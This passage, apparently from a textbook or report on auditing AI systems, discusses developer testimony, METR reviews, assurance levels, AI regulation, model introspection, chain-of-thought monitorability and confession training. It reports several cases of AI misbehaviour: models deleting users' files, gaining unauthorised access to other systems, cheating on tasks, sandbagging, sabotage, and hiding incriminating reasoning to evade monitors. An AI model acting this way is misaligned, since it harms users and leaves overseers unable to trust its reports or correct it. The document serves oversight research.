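A readout without alarming words is even weaker evidence. The Jacobian lens mainly finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. The patterns it reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and Claude can still write fluently and recall facts when researchers remove them. If GPT-5.6 deleted home directories by honest mistake, as OpenAI says, it had no plan to destroy files that such a lens could have found. An auditor looking for words like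 "secretly" would probably have seen nothing unusual, but could have read the deletion command in the log of tool calls, if someone had kept one.

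## Statements by AI developers and other people

An auditor can watch an AI assistant tidy a folder, but she can't watch its training, which the developer finished months earlier on its own computers. Outsiders usually have to rely solely on what the developer tells them about the training and many other facts.

### What only the developer knows

Training can make an auditor's own observations misleading. If the developer trained the assistant on the folders that the auditor plans to use, its good behaviour with them is weak evidence of how it treats other folders. If the developer penalised the assistant whenever its written reasoning mentioned deleting files, the assistant may have learned to stop mentioning deletions without learning to stop making them. The auditor would see nothing unusual in either case.

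The developer also knows which safeguards are on, and for whom. An auditor can see the approval prompt on her own account, but a large customer may have asked the developer to switch it off on its accounts.

Unreported tests are harder to discover, because the published results contain no sign of them. If a faulty assistant has a 20% chance of passing any one deletion test by luck, it has about a 62% chance of passing at least two of ten independent tests. The developer can then publish the passes and omit the failures without publishing anything false.

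Companies also use models that they haven't released. The Indian Express (2026), in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reported that Anthropic had built several such models in six months. Outsiders know them only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and those names became public only because Anthropic shared them with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems. Tests of Anthropic's public products could not have covered these models.

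Developers publish some of what they know in system cards. In its card for GPT-5, OpenAI said that the model answered questions faster than earlier models and that the company had made significant advances in reducing hallucinations, which are facts that a model makes up. Outsiders can time the model's answers and test it for made-up facts, but they have to rely on OpenAI's account of its own test results and of how it trained the model.

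Some developers now publish a full argument. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment (AI systems acting on goals that their developers did not intend) has eight numbered claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong concealed capabilities. Anthropic also lists reasons it might be wrong. For example, its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The numbering makes the argument easier to challenge, but much of the evidence under each claim is Anthropic's account of its own work.

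A developer can also be wrong about its own systems. On 30 July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while assembling records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no other case as serious.

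Anthropic's July statement may well have been honest, but it was incomplete, as the company discovered while preparing to show its records to someone else. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and revised a past assessment of chemical and biological risks as a result. If a head of safety tells an auditor that nobody has found an unauthorised deletion, the auditor should ask which records people searched and which they left out.

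### Employees, contractors and whistleblowers

A company can draw on more information than any other witness, but it profits if people believe it, and the person who signs its statement often didn't see the facts firsthand. Employees are closer to the work, and Gomez and colleagues include staff interviews in their list of sources for internal auditors, along with incident records and test results. An engineer who handles support tickets may know that the assistant deleted a customer's photographs last week, even if the head of safety has never heard of it. But the engineer also has reasons to be careful about what she says, since she may own shares in the company and wants to keep her job.

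Employees who are close to the facts can still be wrong about some of them. In its 2026 investigation of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR used interviews and informal polls on Slack. The Indian Express reported that staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. An earlier randomised trial, described in METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), gives reason to doubt such figures. Experienced programmers took 19% longer over tasks when they were free to use AI tools, yet they thought the tools had made them faster.

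AI tools have improved a great deal since METR ran the trial in early 2025, so it is poor evidence about productivity today. But it does show that honest people can misjudge even whether an effect on their own work is positive or negative. At Anthropic, METR also had benchmark scores for the company's models, which had been rising at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). These scores were better evidence of how fast the models were improving than programmers' sense of their own productivity, since programmers can feel twelve times as productive without their company's models improving twelve times as fast.

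Contractors know things that the company and its staff may not have seen. The same outside partner built the evaluations in all four of Anthropic's incidents. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The partner was well placed to describe how it had set up the tests, but it also had an interest in keeping its client and avoiding blame. If it believed its set-up was isolated, it would have given the same mistaken assurance in good faith about all four.

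A whistleblower is an insider who reveals a danger or wrongdoing that the employer would prefer to keep private. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned in 2026 and accused AI companies of not being nearly careful enough. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in the newsletter post *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson's testimony is credible partly because he had excellent access and people rarely give up such a job lightly, but a departing employee may still have a grievance or generalise from one bad team.

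The passage Mowshowitz quotes is also a judgement about culture, and an auditor can do little with it until she has the facts behind it. She would want to ask Robinson whether anyone left a test result out of a system card, who made that decision, and which document would show it. If he has never mentioned deleted files, that isn't evidence that no files were deleted, because he may not have dealt with them.

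Mowshowitz describes a growing group of employees who have quit AI companies in protest. Their accounts corroborate one another only if each employee saw something different.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to include protected channels for whistleblowers and, for the most demanding audits, bounties for people who reveal hidden computing power or theft. Bounties would encourage disclosures from people who now have only reasons to stay silent. But they would also give a witness a financial interest in her accusation, so the auditor would need to find records that support it.

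### An evaluator's report is testimony too

METR's staff observe a model's transcripts directly when they read them, but readers of METR's report have only METR's statement about the transcripts. Those readers have to consider METR's competence and honesty, and also what the developer let METR see and publish.

METR is unusually open about the terms on which it works with AI companies. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and METR (2026) states that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it access to models and free use of them. It could do far less of this work without that access, so it still has a reason to maintain good relations with the companies.

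In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of four companies, METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected the pilot's design, including its offer of a "silent exit option". If a company can leave quietly, readers can't tell whether the companies that stayed are typical. METR also removed some interesting supporting details without noting each removal, because it judged them not important enough to its conclusions. It sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before planned publication, to give notice, not to seek approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

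Most evaluators have disclosed much less. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems from October 2023 to February 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. They scored how thoroughly each report covered nine matters, giving 0 for nothing, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The averages show where readers have to guess:

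| What a reader would want to know | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations of the evaluation | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who they were | 0.75 |
| What they assumed | 0.56 |
| What access and resources they had | 0.35 |
| How the developer chose and paid them | 0.15 |

Thirteen of the 20 reports contained nothing about access, and 17 contained nothing about selection or payment. No report scored 2 on either. METR's own reports from that period all scored 0 on selection and payment, so the gap extends beyond developers. Average scores over all the matters ranged from 0.56 to 1.44 among Google DeepMind's four documents.

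Staufer and colleagues scored only disclosure, so a low score doesn't mean that the tests were bad. A report could get full marks for stating openly that nobody had reviewed it. But readers can't tell how much weight to give a finding of "no dangerous behaviour" unless they know what access the evaluators had. The evaluators may have examined the whole system, or they may have had only an ordinary user account for an afternoon.

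### Four levels of reliance on the company

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to show readers how much an auditor took on trust. A level describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with the highest level of assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion | What the audit can miss |
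|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | The company's representations, largely at face value | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
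| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, safety cases, decision records and interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving her; conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence | The auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
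| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Records of computing power show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident logs | Very little, even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on retraining | Entirely new ways of evading checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

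Suppose the developer tells the auditor that customers have version 4.2 of the file assistant, the version she tested. At AAL-1, she records this as the company's representation. At AAL-2, she compares the answers of the system customers have with those of the system she tested to confirm that they match. At AAL-3, she can follow each deployment as it happens. At AAL-4, she allows for the possibility that somebody has tampered with the system that reports the deployments.

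Only AAL-1 was feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote. They thought that, with enough investment, AAL-2 could be ready by early to mid-2026, and possibly AAL-3 by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. Their cost estimates, which they also call loose, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and about $1 million or more for AAL-2. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for leading AI systems in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

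For ordinary products, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is probably the most valuable. A developer whose assistant deletes files is more likely to have been careless than to have cheated deliberately, as Volkswagen did, and AAL-2 is designed to catch carelessness, selective reporting and policies that staff ignore. The higher levels make more sense where a company or government would gain a great deal by cheating, for example under an agreement between rival countries to limit AI.

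### METR's checklist for GPT-5

In August 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release to see whether it or slightly more advanced models posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR measured what the model could do on its own and had an AI system review the model's written reasoning. METR reported that this review caught many cases of cheating on tasks and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose.

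The reliability of these observations depended on facts that METR couldn't observe. METR's measurement of GPT-5's abilities could be too low if OpenAI had supplied a weaker version than the one it planned to release. The model's reasoning would be poor evidence about sandbagging if OpenAI had trained that reasoning to look innocent. METR therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements and monitoring were not misleading.

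With its checklist, METR in effect asked OpenAI to rule out some reasons for distrusting METR's own evidence. This is a sensible use of testimony, because OpenAI had to vouch only for particular facts about the model, which its engineers would know, and not for the conclusion that GPT-5 was safe enough. But METR's tests might not have revealed a wrong answer, because the checklist covered the points on which the tests could mislead.

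Readers also saw only part of the exchange. Lucas Sato of METR, answering a question on the forum LessWrong, said that METR had left out details and specific wording of the checklist, along with some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, but that no redaction affected its conclusions. Still, a reader who sees only a paraphrase can't tell whether OpenAI said "we did not train the model on its reasoning" or made the weaker claim "we did not knowingly train the model on its reasoning".

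METR kept using the method. In November 2025, it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later model for programming, and judged it a low-risk improvement on GPT-5. METR estimated from its own tests that the model would succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 42 minutes. It also believed that there had been "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". METR could not observe training incentives by questioning the model, so it must have relied largely on OpenAI for that part. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR had the model's raw reasoning, a second version labelled "railfree" and updated answers to a questionnaire, none of which was intended to show whether the model would delete users' files.

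### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's own risk arguments in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. METR saw drafts with and without the redactions. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of a sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits.

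In March 2026, METR reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, using both Anthropic's material and its own evidence. That evidence included measurements of how long a task the model could complete and preliminary results from tests METR had not yet published (METR, 2026). The measurements were independent of Anthropic's argument because METR had not made them for the review. METR learned about Anthropic's internal safeguards mostly from documents, though later that month it also published the results of an attempt to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents.

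A review can be valuable even when the reviewer checks few facts, because an auditor can accept every fact in a report and still find that the facts don't support its conclusion. In May 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

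The autumn reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report had very different access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the evidence Anthropic described would support its claims, but they had to accept that Anthropic had run the tests and got those results. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change any conclusion.

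A right of veto matters even if nobody uses it, because readers never see the reviews that a company blocks. If Anthropic blocked unfavourable reviews, the published ones would be more favourable than the full set. The critical review in May is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't block them, or at least not all of them.

The newest review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, appeared on 5 November 2026 after an 11-week investigation. METR had a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data, and it interviewed staff. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In length and access, the investigation looks closer to AAL-2 than to an AAL-1 audit, which takes a few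 weeks, though some of the evidence was still testimony from Anthropic's staff.

The dispute over the threshold is partly about criteria. Anthropic wrote the threshold and had updated it since its previous risk report. An auditee that sets its own criteria can pass an audit by choosing easy ones, so it is useful that METR judged the level of risk and the threshold separately. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's rules also allow the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request an external review of the company's risk report, but the Trust had not done so when he wrote.

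For outsiders, redaction is the main weakness of the November work. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's admission that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. He notes that the redacted material included the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that material is missing and roughly where, but they have to take METR's word for what it contains.

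### What the rules require

The law could require a developer to make a statement, to let somebody check it, or both. So far, the rules mostly require statements.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its eighth commitment requires each signatory to decide who is responsible for assessing how well it manages systemic risks, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues point out that the company may choose whether its own staff or outsiders do the assessment. The code also asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. Signatories may skip this if a model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable.

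California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report on each new model before they release it. They must disclose in the report how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any. The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It also protects employees who work on such risks from retaliation if they report serious dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report.

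Under the original 2025 version of SB 813, another Californian bill, the state would have approved private organisations to certify AI systems, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. Such a scheme rewards developers for getting an independent check, but it also gives them a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 comes closest to a call for an audit. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed it. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that dropped its auditor would risk embarrassment but not a fine.

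State law may also change. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress and that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. He thought the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others.

Even a strict reading of these rules would do little for users of a file assistant, because SB 53 concerns catastrophes, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Ordinary consumer law covers a developer's false promise that its assistant won't delete users' photographs.

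### When a statement is enough

Relying on statements saves time and money. An engineer can say in a minute which version customers have, while an outsider might need weeks to establish the same fact. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the least demanding audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a small developer could spend on a better approval prompt instead.

Secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding documents than companies often suggest. Some facts are dangerous to share, such as how to get round a filter that blocks advice on weapons, and privacy law protects customers' files. But a company can usually show one auditor a document that it can't make public. METR (2026), for example, sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, from public to sealed off within the organisation.

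The threat of punishment can make a statement more credible by deterring lies, but it does not directly reduce ignorance. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the head of safety's assurance raised the auditor's belief in the claim from 50% to 62%. If a heavy fine cut the chance of her lying about deletions she knew of from 22% to 2%, her assurance would raise the auditor's belief to only 66%. If the company also had to search its complaints and logs before she signed, and this cut the chance of her not knowing about deletions from 50% to 10%, the auditor's belief would rise to 89%. A law that punishes false statements therefore works much better if it also requires the company to find out the truth.

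Punishment also does little to prevent omissions, because a system card can leave out a failed deletion test without containing a false sentence. An auditor can address this by asking the developer to sign a list of every deletion test it ran, with the words "this list is complete". The developer then has to disclose the failed test or sign something false, and a former employee who remembers the test can show that the list is wrong.

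Relying on statements is hardest to justify where a mistake would be catastrophic or impossible to detect afterwards. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people, as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. If an AI assistant deletes files without authorisation, the mistake is usually easier to detect, because the user notices that her files are gone. If the developer says that it keeps backups for thirty days, the auditor could reasonably accept its word on many other details of the assistant and spend her time testing the backup claim by deleting a file and asking for it back.

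## What AI systems say about themselves

Suppose an auditor asks the file assistant whether it has ever deleted anything without permission, and it answers, "No, I always ask first." She has directly observed that the model produced those words. If she uses them as evidence that no files are missing, she is relying on testimony. The answer is also a self-report, which is anything an AI system says about its own states, reasoning, knowledge or past actions.

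The model is not an independent witness, because it is the system under audit and its developer trained it to answer as it does. A developer that wants the model to ask before deleting files may train it on text about an assistant that asks. The model may then write "I always ask first" because of that text, whether or not it does ask. If the developer's head of safety gives the same assurance, the two statements may match only because both reflect what the developer intended, in which case the model's answer doesn't corroborate hers.

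### The model as a witness

Schum's tests of a human witness (access, accuracy and honesty) also work for a model if the auditor adapts them.

A model usually has good access to what it did earlier in a session, because the software feeds it the session's text, including its own commands, each time it answers. It lacks that access if the software has dropped the start of a long session or if a second agent ran the command. It normally has no record of its sessions with other customers, so it cannot reliably report whether it has ever deleted a file without permission.

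A model with good access can still be inaccurate. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 deleted a home directory by mistake. A model that does this may report afterwards, with no intent to mislead, that it removed a temporary folder. Honesty is harder to define than accuracy, since people disagree about whether models believe anything. The auditor can ask the narrower question of whether training rewarded the model for giving this answer even when the information available to it supported a different one.

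A model's words may also repeat training text and report nothing, a problem human witnesses seldom have. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that the training data include demonstrations of introspection, which give models a "playbook" for acting as if they could introspect. A recited answer can still be true. In Lindsey's example, a model correctly describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" because it learned to do so, without inspecting its own design. If the model would have written the same words whether or not they were true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the auditor learns nothing from them.

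### Predicting its own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model knows anything about its own behaviour that an outsider couldn't learn by watching it. They asked models how they would respond to a given prompt, with questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?", then ran the prompt in a separate conversation to check. At first the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. So the researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also trained a different model on the first model's behaviour, and tested both on sets of prompts that neither had seen.

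Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, at 49.4% against 36.6%. In another test, training GPT-4o on a different model's answers changed its behaviour. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour.

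This is evidence that models have some access to their own tendencies, but critics have found gaps in it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that one model may predict itself better than another can because the two differ in their training or design, not because either introspects. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduced a benchmark meant to separate self-knowledge from what an outside observer could infer, and concluded that leading models do have privileged access to how they tend to act. However, good performance did not automatically carry over from one model or task to another.

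For an auditor, the limits that Binder and colleagues found matter more than this dispute. The models did no better than simple guessing when asked about long answers they would write, such as the sentiment of a film review. GPT-4o, given records of Llama's behaviour, did at least as well as Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" (76.5% accuracy against 74.5%). An assistant that tidies a folder carries out a long series of steps, so there is little reason to expect it to predict its own deletions. Binder and colleagues also note that anyone who wants to know what a model would do in a situation can usually just run it.

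### Detecting an injected thought

An auditor can't learn what is happening inside a model, such as whether it is concealing a plan, by running it. Asking the model could help, but in an ordinary conversation nobody knows the right answer. Lindsey therefore put a known answer inside the model, so that he could check what it reported.

He recorded a model's activations when it was asked to talk about a word such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference, v, is a list of numbers that represents the concept. He then added it to the activations h at one layer while the model answered a question:

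new h = h + (strength × v)

The researchers told the model that they might inject "thoughts" in this way, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To pass, the model had to say yes and name the concept. It also had to report the injection before writing the concept's name, because after that it could have inferred the injection from its own output.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of the time. In 100 trials where Lindsey injected nothing, the released Claude models never falsely claimed to detect an injected thought. Injecting the same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so the injections did not simply make it more agreeable. Some of its failures were odd, such as an answer after an injection of "ocean" that began, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

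The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested the model had noticed the concept. An auditor looking for a hidden plan is closer to this situation, because she can't tell the model what to look for.

Other researchers have repeated the experiment on open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how detection arises, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The rates below are for detecting an injection, but Claude's rate counts a detection only if it also named the concept.

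| Model | Reported an injection when there was one | Reported one when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | About 20% | 0 of 100 trials |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 0 of 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7% | 0 of 50 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B, before its training as an assistant (Macar and colleagues) | About 40% | 42.3% |
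| Gemma 3 27B, trained as an assistant (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 0% |
| The trained Gemma, with its refusal mechanism suppressed (Macar and colleagues) | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The Gemma results show how much the value of a model's testimony can depend on how its developer trains it. Before its training as an assistant, the model reported an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one, so its answers were not useful evidence. Training removed the false alarms, but it apparently also taught the model to deny having thoughts. Detection rose sixfold when the researchers suppressed a pattern in the activations that makes the model refuse requests.

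A denial from the trained model is very weak evidence that there was no injection. The model denies an injection 100% of the time when there is none and 89.2% of the time when there is one, so a denial favours no injection by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. With refusal suppressed, that ratio rises to about 2.6, and a yes favours an injection by about 8.7. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar effect without altering the model. When they gave a Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. Its activations had contained signs of the injections even when it denied them.

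### What a detection shows

A model may correctly report that a concept was injected but be unable to identify it, as often happened with Qwen in Lederman and Mahowald's experiments. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", regardless of which concept the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to a theory of human introspection in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation.

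The model was also suggestible. In one of the settings where detection worked well, Qwen answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It answered yes less often to such questions than to the question about injections, so Lederman and Mahowald still think that it detected them. But an auditor with only one answer could not tell whether the model had detected something or was just following the question's suggestion.

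Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked whether the models were detecting interference with their activations or just an odd situation. They added trials in which they injected nothing, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, frequently classified these trials as injections. When given a choice between a manipulated prompt, an injected thought and neither, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two manipulations apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that passing the original test doesn't prove that models can introspect, but they don't rule it out.

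Detection may also require less self-knowledge than it seems. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activations while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which sentence they had altered. They also trained a simple classifier to answer the same question from the activations. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. By the end of training, the model was right 89.6% of the time and the classifier 99.1%. The trained model's accuracy was 37.7% when the researchers altered activations at a later layer.

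The classifier even did better than chance on an untrained network. The alteration therefore leaves an obvious trace, and a model could learn to report it without any general ability to inspect itself. For an auditor with white-box access, measuring the activations may work much better than asking the model about them. If she has only black-box access, a model's assurance that it has no hidden plans is weak evidence.

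### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor might read there, "The user asked me to tidy up, so I can delete the duplicates." A chain of thought differs from ordinary testimony because the model uses its earlier words to generate later ones, so they can help produce the answer, as written working can when a person does a sum. But they can also be a plausible explanation for an answer the model would have given anyway.

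A chain of thought is faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer. One way to test this is to tamper with the text. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers truncated, paraphrased or added mistakes to the reasoning of Claude models. If a model gives the same answer with half its steps removed, the answer probably didn't depend on them.

Researchers can also test a model's account of its reasoning by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. In most of these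 cases, then, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned why the answer changed.

The problem also arises without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it on standard tests. One sign it used was a model giving the same answer to contradictory questions and justifying it differently each time. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

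An auditor may only need the text to contain enough information to catch misbehaviour, a property called monitorability, rather than a faithful account of every step. *Lie to Me* notes that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors. Suppose the assistant writes that it is deleting some files because they are duplicates. That may be its real reason, but the auditor will miss the problem if the text doesn't mention that the user had already refused permission.

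### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

By 2026, developers were relying on chains of thought to monitor their own models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better at controlling what appeared in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. The news site Forkast reported that OpenAI's measure of control over the chain of thought had risen from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

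OpenAI noted that its evidence that Astra could evade monitors came largely from tests that told it to do so. It had seen no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. These points are reassuring about deliberate evasion, but the problem is wider. The LessWrong post *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* quotes the system card as also reporting a decrease on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests. The card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

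Lower monitorability also makes it harder to interpret OpenAI's simulation in which Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the flagging system catches 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, because Astra's reasoning reveals less. If the two models misbehaved equally often, Astra would still get half as many flags. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, but an auditor should ask how much the flags depended on the chain of thought.

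AI models' reasoning may keep getting harder to read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at the reported use of "looped Transformers", which can pass information through the same layers several times before writing anything. A model built this way can do more of its work without putting it into words. Several experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

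OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Auditors should still read it, because a sentence such as "the user hasn't approved this, but I will delete it anyway" is a strong lead. But the better a model becomes at controlling its reasoning, the less an auditor can conclude from the absence of such a sentence.

### Training models to confess

Developers can also train a model to report its own misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answered a user, a system message prompted it to write a separate report called a confession. The model had to list the instructions its answer should have followed, analyse whether it had followed each one, and note any uncertainties.

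During training, a second AI model scored the confession only for honesty, and this score never affected the reward for the main answer. The model could therefore admit to cheating on a task without losing any reward. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model printed "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without getting the lengths right, then admitted in its confession that it had failed. Anyone can check this admission without trusting the model, by counting the words.

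OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. It reports an average probability of 4.4% that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess. As worded, this is a share of all responses, but an auditor needs to know the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of its responses, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

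OpenAI says that almost all the missed confessions happened because the model was confused, for instance when it didn't realise that it had made a mistake. This is better than deliberate concealment, but it means that a confession would probably have missed GPT-5.6's accidental deletions of users' files. Asking the model to list the commands it ran, as well as any wrongdoing, would help, because it could report a command even if it had misunderstood the effect.

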